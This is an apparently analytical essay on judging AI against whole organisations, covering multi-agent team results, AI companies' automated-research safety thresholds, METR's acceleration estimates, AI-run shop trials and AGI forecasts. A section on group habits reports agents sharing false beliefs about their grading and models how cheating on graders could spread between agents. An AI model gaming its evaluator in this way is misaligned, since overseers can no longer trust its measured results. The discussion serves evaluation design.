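Kim and colleagues found that teams made software work slightly worse, while Zhan and colleagues found that groups made it considerably better. These results are compatible because the two studies used different budgets and tasks. Kim's teams had to share one agent's budget, and each task was to fix a single fault. In Zhan's study, Agensh gave every agent its own budget and a program with enough separate features to keep hundreds of them busy.

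### Ten thousand agents and one theorem

In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's article that month, *"Why would you ruin your career?"* Genewein and colleagues mention the proof among the kinds of work that almost anyone might be able to afford if computing costs keep falling.

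A single agent would have to work continuously for a century to use as much computing time as the group did, so nobody can compare the two on equal terms. A run with 100 agents would be practical and would help show how many were needed. Without that run, the proof shows that a very large group can solve a famous problem, but not that a smaller group would have failed.

Mathematics also suits large groups for a reason that has little to do with teamwork. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the key idea. If 10,000 agents try separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is

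$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 63\%$$

The group needs only a way to recognise the right answer, as when a computer checks a formal proof. A company can't choose a business strategy this way, because it may take years to find out which of 10,000 proposals was good. The calculation also assumes the attempts are independent, but copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots, so the real chance would probably be lower.

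In a September 2026 interview cited by Imas and colleagues, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents, as opposed to single agents' ability to work on long problems. Imas and colleagues add that, according to OpenAI researchers, agents trained to work together easily fall into working separately.

Brown's figure is an informed guess, and it isn't obvious how anyone would measure it, because if a proof required both an excellent model and thousands of copies, there is no natural way to divide the credit between them. Still, the estimate fits the other evidence fairly well. Large groups can achieve a lot by making many attempts at once, even if their members work together poorly.

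The origin of the method is disputed. Live Science reports that mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If the main idea came from outside, the run would be better evidence that agents can carry out a difficult plan than that they can invent one.

### Habits that spread through a group

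A group can also behave differently from its members in ways unrelated to how much they produce. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) warns that groups can beat single agents at tasks that need a broad search, but can also have coordination failures that single-agent measures miss. For example, mistakes and bad habits could pass from one agent to another.

A mistaken belief may have taken hold in a group in July 2026, when about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately began exchanging messages. According to Imas and colleagues, the agents shared false beliefs about how they were being graded. We can't tell from one incident how common this is, but testing agents one at a time wouldn't reveal whether it will happen in a group.

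If agents copy one another's cheating, tests of single agents could also predict poorly how much a group cheats. Suppose an evaluator tests agents one at a time, finds that 2% cheat, and so expects about five agents in a group of 250 to cheat. More could cheat if others copy those five.

Suppose each cheating agent has three neighbours who haven't yet seen anyone cheat, and 40% of those neighbours copy the cheating. Each cheating agent then leads to 1.2 more on average, and cheating would keep spreading until it ran out of new agents to reach. With two such neighbours, each would lead to 0.8 more on average, and the spread would die out. The same agents could therefore look honest in one organisation and corrupt in another, depending on who can see whose work.

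Cutting agents off from one another would limit the spread of bad habits, but it would also remove much of the benefit of having a group. Agensh's shared log lets a thousand agents use one agent's discovery soon afterward, and bad habits could spread the same way. Cheating could also inflate the measured gains, because a larger group might score higher partly by finding and sharing more ways to fool the grader. Hidden tests, like those in ProgramBench, make cheating harder. An evaluator would still need to test the whole group with the size and connections it will have in use.

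## Thresholds based on how fast an organisation's work gets done

One way to test a group of agents as a whole is to measure its tempo, or how soon it gets the work done. If a company takes 12 months to finish a project and the agents do it equally well in three, they are four times as fast, regardless of how many there are or how long each one runs.

The most detailed criteria of this kind come from AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each specified how far AI would have to automate or speed up their own research before they need stronger safety measures. These are warning thresholds, not definitions of AGI, but most compare AI with a research organisation rather than a single person.

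### The AI companies' own thresholds

Each company asks whether AI can replace its researchers and whether AI has made progress faster.

| Company | AI replaces researchers | AI speeds up progress |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Critical level) | A superhuman research scientist | A new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Anthropic | The entire research staff, at up to five times the cost | Twice the rate expected without significant AI help |
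| Google | Any team working on AI capabilities, at about the same cost | Substantially faster than in the past |

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also has a lower level called High. AI reaches it when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would. At that level, OpenAI won't release a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and at the Critical level it must do so during development. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI never explains what separates a "superhuman research-scientist" from today's AI, which is already superhuman at some narrow tasks. The calendar test is clearer. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its model o1 to o3, and an equivalent step would have to take about four weeks. But a company still decides for itself when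 a model is good enough to count as a new generation.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold that is met if Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. The second condition requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions, and twice the fastest such rate it has seen over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, caused a substantial part of the doubling. This wording took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

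AI reaches the lower level in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) when Google has used it in its own development work and progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" as a result. Google gives no figure for "substantially". At the higher level, AI can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that works on AI capabilities. "Any team" could mean every team or just one, and automating one small team would be much easier. Google expects the acceleration to come more from "systems of models integrated with workflows" than from a model alone, so it is evaluating something close to the whole organisation.

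### What it takes to double the pace

Anthropic measures progress by multiplying gains. If the computing power used for training triples in a normal year, and better methods make each unit of it three times as effective, the combined gain is ninefold. A year at double that rate has to bring two years' worth of progress, which is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) rather than an 18-fold one.

If computing power still only triples, better methods have to supply the other factor of 27. In a normal year they supply a factor of 3, and 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, so researchers would have to make three years' worth of improvements in one year. In this example, AI has to triple the pace of research to double the pace of overall progress.

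Making researchers three times as productive probably wouldn't double the pace of progress. *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's position, explains that even a fourfold gain isn't enough, because of diminishing returns. A company could therefore report truthfully that its engineers get four times as much done and still be below the threshold.

In February 2026, Anthropic defined the threshold as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers noticed that "progress" could refer to researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic specified that it meant progress in capabilities.

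Anthropic also changed the group it compares AI with. In March 2025, it had split its threshold into two levels, and the lower one required AI to fully automate entry-level research work. That is close to a parity definition, with a junior researcher as the human standard. By 10 February 2026, Anthropic found it "increasingly difficult" to rule out confidently that its models had reached this level, though it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not. Two weeks later it adopted a new policy, which now compares AI with the entire research staff. The new threshold is much harder to reach by replacing people, but it is also closer to Anthropic's concern that AI progress could speed itself up. Google's list of changes for April 2026 includes none to its two research levels.

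### Has any company met its threshold?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports five tests of AI research skill. In one, the model tried to fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days. Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41, which OpenAI says is below its indicative threshold for High. Another test measures how much an agent can shorten the training of a small language model. Astra beat its predecessor, but OpenAI cautions that this doesn't show it can run training at the largest scale. Both tests give one agent one task, so they are evidence of how good an assistant Astra would be, but they can't measure how long OpenAI takes to produce a new generation of models.

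Anthropic has reached different conclusions in its latest assessments. In July 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its research staff. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the assessments that followed. In August, Anthropic estimated that its progress had accelerated by less than a factor of 2. On 9 November, it judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The next day, it told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what its current models had shown.

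These statements don't contradict each other, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Zinner points out that benchmark scores improve only after the research behind them is finished, so a company that waited for the scores would act too late. That is a good reason to count forecasts in a safety policy, but a poor one to count them in a definition of AGI, because a company can predict that AI will double the pace of research before it has AI that does.

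The best outside measurement comes from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. METR measured how fast Anthropic's models gained points on an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. The rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

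The result depends on how METR analyses the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR treats the benchmarks in different ways, and 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the rise, AI alone would have brought it to about 1.7. That could still meet Anthropic's threshold, which requires only that AI account for a substantial part of a doubling.

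METR also reviewed Anthropic's August report, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. According to Zinner, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private version of the report, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards the threshold not having been crossed by then. The uncertainty is too large for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter much. Readers also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

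### Milestones stated in copies and speed

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines some of its milestones by how many copies of an AI a company can run and how fast they work. The research for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* defines a "superhuman coder" as an AI that finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies at that speed for each of its research engineers, using only 5% of its computing power in total.

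A laboratory with 200 engineers would need 6,000 copies, which together would write as much code as 180,000 excellent engineers. The definition covers the programming that research needs, but not deciding which experiments to run. A later milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", extends the same idea to the whole job of research.

This definition is more specific than most institutional thresholds because it fixes the share of computers used, the number of copies and their speed. An evaluator could time a sample of coding tasks and calculate how many copies fit into 5% of the computers. But the result would measure the labour available to the company, not how soon it finishes its work. The AI Futures Project itself estimated that 900 times as much coding labour would make research on AI methods only about five times as fast.

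The project later adopted a milestone that is closer to a test of speed. An "automated coder" is an AI good enough that a laboratory could dismiss all its human coders and still progress as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. There is no need to specify a number of copies under this definition, but nobody can observe the same laboratory under both conditions.

### Why work that is 100 times faster may finish only nine times sooner

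Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 90 days of the work 100 times faster. That part now takes 0.9 days. The other ten days stay the same, so the project takes 10.9 days and finishes about nine times sooner. In general, if AI makes a share *f* of the work *k* times faster, the speed-up of the whole is

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k} = \frac{1}{0.1 + 0.9/100} \approx 9.2$$

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a program gains from extra processors.

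| Share of the work AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Making 99% of an organisation's work ten times faster saves exactly as much time as making 90% of it 100 times faster. Once AI is fast, an organisation gains more from giving it more of the work than from making it faster.

In an AI laboratory, the remaining tenth would include experiments, approvals, and physical steps such as installing new chips and replacing broken ones. Someone can think of a better training method in a minute and then wait a week for the chips to finish testing it. Before GPT-6 Astra became widely available inside OpenAI, it had to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use, and OpenAI paused work that didn't comply with its new safeguards.

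Some of these delays serve a purpose. A laboratory could work faster by dropping its safety reviews, so a fair comparison has to require the same checks of the human organisation and the AI one.

The formula assumes that the tasks stay the same, which they may not. If better planning halves the number of experiments, the ten days of waiting become five, and the speed-up rises from 9.2 to about 17. If people have to review far more code and the ten days become 20, the speed-up falls to 4.8. The formula also assumes that the steps follow one another, but an organisation that can do other useful work while it waits loses less time.

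The same arithmetic makes it hard to predict from today's pace how fast an organisation could become. A speed-up of 2 could mean that half of the work has become instant, so any further gain requires automating the other half. It could also mean that 90% of the work has become 2.25 times faster, which leaves room for the total speed-up to reach 10. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses METR's finding that nothing it observed at Anthropic would stop the acceleration. That is some evidence for the second case, but bottlenecks become more visible as everything else speeds up. In the 100-day project, waiting takes up 10% of the time at first and 92% once AI has made the rest 100 times faster. A company that recorded this share each month would get an early sign that it was approaching the limit.

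### Shops run by AI

Outsiders can check a shop's results more easily than work done inside an AI laboratory. In 2025, in a trial called Project Vend, Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money. The model passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and was easily persuaded to give discounts.

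Anthropic tried again later that year with newer models and better tools, and in most weeks the shop no longer lost money. An AI "chief executive" that supervised the shopkeeper was less useful than fixed procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Better organisation can therefore improve results a good deal, but this trial changed the model and the procedures together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

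The San Francisco store that Huxiu describes was a harder test because it had staff to manage and rent to pay. It lost $62,000 in four months, or $15,500 a month, but every new shop has opening costs such as shelves and a deposit. If those costs made up $40,000 of the loss, the shop was losing $5,500 a month from trading. The late rent and the carelessly approved leave are better evidence of bad management than the total loss.

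Project Vend had no comparison shop run by a human manager with the same budget and customers, so nobody can tell how much of the loss a competent person would have avoided. The customers were also unusually difficult, because they were office workers who enjoyed tricking an AI into giving them discounts.

Running a shop can test whether an AI is able to keep an organisation going, but it is a poor test of speed, because even a manager who decides everything in a second has to wait for customers. A project with a definite end can test how soon the AI gets things done.

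### What a sound test would need

For a project such as moving a 500-person company's payroll to new software, the test's organisers give the same assignment, documents and access to several human firms and several groups of AI agents. They need more than one firm because some are badly run, and beating the worst would prove little.

Anyone comparing AI agents with human firms also has to decide whether the firms may use AI. OpenAI avoids the problem by comparing its pace with its pace in 2024, and Anthropic by estimating what its progress would have been without significant AI help. A firm working without AI today would be a poor substitute for either baseline, since its staff may be out of practice at working without it. Letting the firms use AI as they normally do is more realistic, but it tests whether agents still gain anything from human colleagues, which is a different question.

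The measured time should run from when the client gives the assignment to when the client accepts the result, so that it includes waiting, checking and corrections. The threshold should also limit cost. Suppose the agents finish in three weeks for $2 million, and a typical firm takes 12 weeks and charges $500,000. The agents are four times as fast and four times as expensive. They would meet Anthropic's cost limit of a factor of five but not Google's requirement of roughly equal cost.

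The organisers should also log every instance of human help, including who gave it, how long it took and what it was for. Recording hours alone isn't enough, because an engineer who spends five minutes pointing out that the plan won't work may affect the result more than someone who spends a day carrying boxes. The test should therefore specify in advance which kinds of help the agents may have, such as physical work and legally required signatures, and count anything else as a rescue. For security reasons, Anthropic already plans to keep comprehensive logs of its critical AI development work. Similar logs would show how much of an organisation's work still depends on people.

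The run has to be long enough for the consequences of bad decisions to show. A payroll system can work perfectly in March and produce the wrong tax forms at the end of the year. A shop can look healthy for weeks while it isn't paying its rent. OpenAI's requirement that the faster pace last several months guards against a similar problem, where a company has one lucky quarter.

Chance matters too. Suppose the monthly profits of similar shops typically differ by about $10,000 (one standard deviation), and AI management really costs a shop $5,000 a month. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each side needs

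$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 10{,}000^2}{5{,}000^2} \approx 63 \text{ shop-months}$$

That is 11 AI-run shops and 11 human-run ones for about six months. The real number would be higher, because a shop that does badly in May will probably do badly in June. The San Francisco trial supplied four shop-months, all from one of the two groups.

### Can anyone afford to run it?

If 11 shops each lost money as fast as the one in San Francisco, they would lose about $1 million in six months. The results could also be out of date by the time they were available. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and by November ARC Prize was listing results for GPT-6.2. Nobody could repeat the test exactly, because the customers and the economy would be different a year later. These serious objections help explain why most evaluators prefer benchmarks.

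They apply less to tests of speed. If agents are ten times as fast as a firm that needs a year, they will finish in about five weeks. If they are slower, the organisers can stop after a year at the latest, because the agents will already have failed. The human completion times can come from records of finished projects, so nobody has to wait for people to do the work. OpenAI does this on a small scale when it tests its models on bugs that its researchers have already fixed. But the records have to be private, or the agents may have seen the solution in training, and many companies don't record how long each part of a project took.

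Agents are also easier to test repeatedly than people. An evaluator can restore a group of agents to its original state and give it the same payroll project 20 times, whereas employees at a human firm would remember the first attempt. This works as long as the project takes place mostly inside computers, because the evaluator can't reset real customers.

An evaluator can run a simulated business through a year of trading in an afternoon. But the simulation's designers decide how suppliers and customers behave, and may leave out the delays and misunderstandings that make real organisations slow. Evaluators could use simulations to choose a few systems to try in real organisations, then use those trials to check whether the simulations had ranked the systems correctly.

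METR's study of Anthropic avoids most of the cost by observing an organisation doing the work it would do anyway. But this means METR can't remove the AI and see what happens, so it has to estimate how much of the change AI caused. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure, so the measurements may also become less reliable.

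Researchers can use old records and repeated runs to establish within weeks that agents finish a payroll project sooner than a firm does. But they can't use any of these shortcuts to test how well an AI-run organisation lasts. Finding out whether agents can keep a real shop open for two years requires a two-year trial.

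## How the choice of definition changes forecasts

Governments and companies that want to prepare for AGI have to rely on forecasts, and those made in 2026 put its arrival anywhere from 2027 to about 2050. The range is wide partly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, and partly because they use "AGI" to refer to different events.

### Every task or every occupation

The clearest evidence that wording affects forecasts comes from a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in autumn 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. To keep the survey short, AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents different questions.

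One group of 1,714 estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which the survey called "high-level machine intelligence". Another 774 estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation, or "full automation of labor". Both groups had to judge what would be possible, not what employers would adopt, and to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

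The researchers expected machines to be able to do every occupation decades after they could beat people at every task, as they had in two earlier surveys. Yet occupations consist largely of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every occupation, or close to it.

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
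| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The 2138 figure comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of 352 researchers. Only some of them were asked about full automation, and that group on average predicted it was 122 years away.

The random split means the two groups probably had similar opinions about AI, so most of the gap probably came from the questions. Grace and colleagues don't know which difference between the questions caused it. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations had first estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Picturing a surgeon at work may make automation seem harder. Some people may also have thought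 of physical work only when they read the word "occupation", or answered about adoption despite the instructions.

The wording had less effect on the early dates. The combined forecasts gave a 10% chance of machines beating people at every task by 2027 and the same chance of their doing so at every occupation by 2037, a gap of only ten years. The word "occupation" seems mainly to have made forecasters take very slow scenarios more seriously.

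Even with a fixed definition, the answers depended on the question format. Half of the respondents named the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, such as 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For the question about tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. Grace and colleagues gave both formats equal weight, so the format doesn't explain the 69-year gap, but its effect is a good reason not to treat 2047 as a precise estimate.

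These forecasts are now out of date. The same researchers predicted that AI would take 27 years to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and it took three. Comparing the two wordings is still useful because the comparison doesn't depend on the forecasts being accurate.

### The two Metaculus questions

Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, has two questions about AGI that journalists and researchers often quote. Each lists tests that a single AI system must pass.

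| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to expose it |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Score 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to; match the 75th percentile of students in SAT mathematics, with fewer than ten such exams in its training data | Score at least 75% in every subject of a broad knowledge test, and 90% on average |
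| Practical skill | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt; assemble a complicated model car from instructions |

In Metaculus's latest available forecasts, published between July and October 2026 while both questions were still open, the median date was 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for general AI. The same forecasting community therefore expects the two versions of "AGI" to arrive about three years apart.

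In September 2025, the expected date for weakly general AI was 16 April 2027, according to Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). In Metaculus' figures from June 2026, it was 23 June 2028, 14 months later, even though AI had improved quickly in the meantime. That delay would be odd if forecasters were judging only how capable AI was, but they may also have doubted that anyone would run the exact tests and publish the results.

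*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the conversation test is the hardest of the four tests for weakly general AI, because it is the only one with an opponent. A judge can ask for something that a commercial model's developer has trained it to refuse, and the polite refusal will reveal that it is an AI. The AI then fails because of company policy, however intelligent it is. There is also no longer a regular contest, since the Loebner Prize was last held in 2019. Metaculus closed a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), as "ambiguous".

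The limit on training data causes a similar difficulty. A model that learned from much of the internet has probably seen more than ten SAT exams, so it could fail to qualify even if it got every answer right.

In other ways the tests are too easy, because a developer could train one model on pronoun puzzles, school mathematics and a video game without making it good at much else. Even the harder question may not match what people mean by AGI. Traders in a small play-money prediction market on Manifold, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance that the first AI to pass would not be general enough to count as AGI. But an AI that could do all the world's office work would fail the same question if it couldn't assemble a model car.

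Some forecasters probably read the tests closely while others forecast AGI as they imagine it. The published median mixes both kinds of answer, so quoting it as "the date of AGI" is misleading.

### Current forecasts side by side

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey about AI with a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The survey defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. This is a parity definition that compares AI with highly skilled people. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median forecast of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the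 superforecasters.

Those dates are panellists' estimates of when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100, which they gave an 80% chance. The experts' overall probability of AGI therefore reaches 50% when their conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Their conditional forecast reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so it reaches 62.5% in roughly 2057.

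The AI Futures Project forecasts milestones in automating AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026), all the forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher, able to replace a company's human researchers, in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which they call top-expert-dominating AI, will arrive before 2028.

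Company leaders tend to give dates without definitions. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* puts their forecast at a 25% chance of AGI by 2026, based on statements from January 2025, and lists the unclear definition as a weakness. Sam Altman has given a date for a specific role. TechCrunch reported in October 2025 that he expected OpenAI to have a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. According to the newsletter *AGI Timelines*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in February 2026 that AGI was "five to eight years" away and stressed that current models are too uneven to qualify.

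Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the *State of AI Report*, which the investor Nathan Benaich published in October 2026, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Benaich scores his predictions every year, and Lee asks how he can score this one.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What has to happen | Median or stated date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | July–October 2026 | One AI passes the "weakly general" tests | September 2027 |
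| Metaculus | July–October 2026 | One AI passes the "general" tests | November 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI beats top-tenth professionals at 90% of non-physical tasks, at limited cost | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI replaces a company's AI researchers | 2027 |
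| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI can do all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Altman | October 2025 | OpenAI has a "legitimate AI researcher" | By 2028 |
| Hassabis | February 2026 | "AGI", with less uneven abilities | 2031–2034 |
| Benaich | October 2026 | "AGI", undefined | 2027 |

Different definitions don't explain all the differences between forecasts in this table. The experts' AGI and the AI Futures Project's top-expert-dominating AI would both do nearly all office work. The project's version requires more skill, because it must be better than the top experts at virtually everything. Yet the project gives it roughly even odds of arriving by the end of 2027, more than 20 years before the experts' median.

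The experts' definition has a cost limit that the other doesn't, but this can explain only a few of those years. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls fourfold each year. At that rate, even an AI that was initially 1,000 times too expensive would meet the limit after five years. Getting most of a panel to agree that AGI exists might add a few more years. The remaining years reflect disagreement about what AI will be able to do.

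Recent evidence favours the earlier dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts predicted that by the end of 2026, the best AI would have a time horizon of 3.4 hours at 80% success on METR's software tasks. Before the survey closed, METR had already published a time horizon of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. (Press reports give the later GPT-6 Astra only 70 minutes, which looks doubtful beside the Mythos result.) *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that superforecasters underestimated 18 months of progress more than the experts did, while company leaders were only a little too optimistic. What the leaders expected within six months mostly happened in six to 18 months.

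A good record over 18 months doesn't prove that a forecaster is right about the whole economy. The AI Futures Project was also surprised by recent progress. In August 2026, its most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that by November AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's report on Anthropic later implied. The November forecast relies heavily on that one report, which has wide margins of error.

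Using the same milestone makes it easier to see what people disagree about. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance that the project's superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027 at less than 50%, "but not so far under 50%". The disagreement is modest, which readers could not have seen if Mowshowitz had only said "AGI".

### What there is to extrapolate

Someone who uses a parity definition can extend the trends in test results. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, two of the forecasters estimated that METR's time horizon doubles every four to four and a half months. Starting from Mythos's 3.1 hours in May 2026, it takes

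$$\log_2\!\left(\frac{8}{3.1}\right) \approx 1.4 \text{ doublings}$$

to reach eight hours, or about six months. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 2030 for the same eight-hour mark, so they must have expected the trend to slow sharply or measured progress in some other way.

The method is less reliable for AGI itself, because someone has to decide which score counts as AGI. Daniel Kokotajlo had thought an AI would need a time horizon of three years to replace a company's programmers. In April, he reduced this to one year. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by more than six months. By August, the project's forecasters had become unhappy with this approach. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it isn't clear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to automating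 the programmers' work.

The preferred method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* is now to extrapolate how much AI speeds programmers up. A speed of 1 means AI gives no help, so if it makes programmers three times as fast, the gain is 2. The paper assumes that AI could replace the programmers once it makes them about 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Going from 2 to 19 takes 3.2 doublings. That would take 16 months at Kokotajlo's estimate of five months per doubling, or about a year at the 3.6 months that employees' own reports imply. This measure is closer to an organisation's work than a test score is, but the programmers may misjudge how much AI helps them.

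Forecasting an institutional threshold also requires estimates of how many copies of a model a company can run. Genewein and colleagues start from three trends. Each year, hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on computing power, and better methods make each unit of it about three times as useful. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. If this growth continued for a decade, a company that can run one copy of a model today could run ten billion.

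These trends are some of the steadiest in AI, but they describe only the supply of labour. Coordination has no comparable trend because researchers have only recently begun to measure it, with different tasks and agents each time. Bottlenecks such as slow experiments and legal approvals vary between organisations and can change suddenly when a law changes. Forecasters using the institutional definition therefore know the labour supply fairly well but mostly have to guess at coordination and bottlenecks.

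### From a parity date to an institutional date

The simplest way to convert one kind of date into the other is to add a lag. Metaculus has a question that seems suited to this, on how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligence will appear, and the median forecast is 28.1 months. Adding that to 3 September 2027, the median date for weakly general AI, gives early January 2030. Taken literally, the forecasters expect superintelligence ten months before the first general AI, whose criteria include passing a knowledge test and building a model car.

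The forecasters probably don't believe that, since only 357 people answered the question about the lag, compared with about 1,900 for general AI, and medians don't simply add up. The middle half of the forecast for the lag runs from 8 months to almost ten years, so there is a good chance of a very long delay, which the median barely reflects. Metaculus also defines superintelligence by comparison with the best individual people, so even a perfect forecast would not give the date when AI overtakes organisations.

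A better conversion states where the lag comes from. Suppose that general AI arrives in November 2030, that each copy is as good as an expert, and that a company can run enough copies to do the work of 10,000 experts. The target is the threshold that Genewein and colleagues set for superintelligence, which with 30,000 experts means 300,000 worker-years of work in a single year, so the company needs 30 times the output it has. The lag in years is

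$$\text{lag} = \frac{\ln G}{\alpha \ln g} + D$$

Here *G* is the shortfall in output (30), *g* is the factor by which the number of copies grows each year, and *D* is the one year the project itself takes. The exponent α describes how well the copies work together. If α is 1, twice as many copies produce twice as much. Imas, Koh and Legg estimated that α is between 0.48 and 0.68 for current AI teams, with a midpoint of 0.58.

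| Yearly growth in copies | Perfect teamwork (α = 1) | Teamwork as measured today (α = 0.58) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Spring 2033 | Spring 2034 |
| 4 times | Spring 2034 | Early 2036 |

In this example, AI reaches the institutional threshold between two and a half and just over five years after it reaches parity. At the slower growth rate, poor teamwork alone adds almost two years. If the company could run enough copies from the start to do the work of 300,000 experts, the only delay would be the year of project work, and AI would reach the threshold in November 2031.

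The estimated date could be much too early or much too late. The actual date would be later if the company used most of its new chips for training or had to wait for slow experiments, and earlier if new models worked together better than current ones do.

### When narrower agents get there first

An AI meets a strict parity definition only when its weakest required ability is good enough. An organisation may need just a few of those abilities. If $t_i$ is the date on which AI masters ability *i*, then

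$$\text{parity date} = \max_{\text{all } i} t_i \qquad \text{institutional date} = \max_{i \text{ needed}} t_i + L$$

where *L* is the lag for assembling enough agents and getting them to work together.

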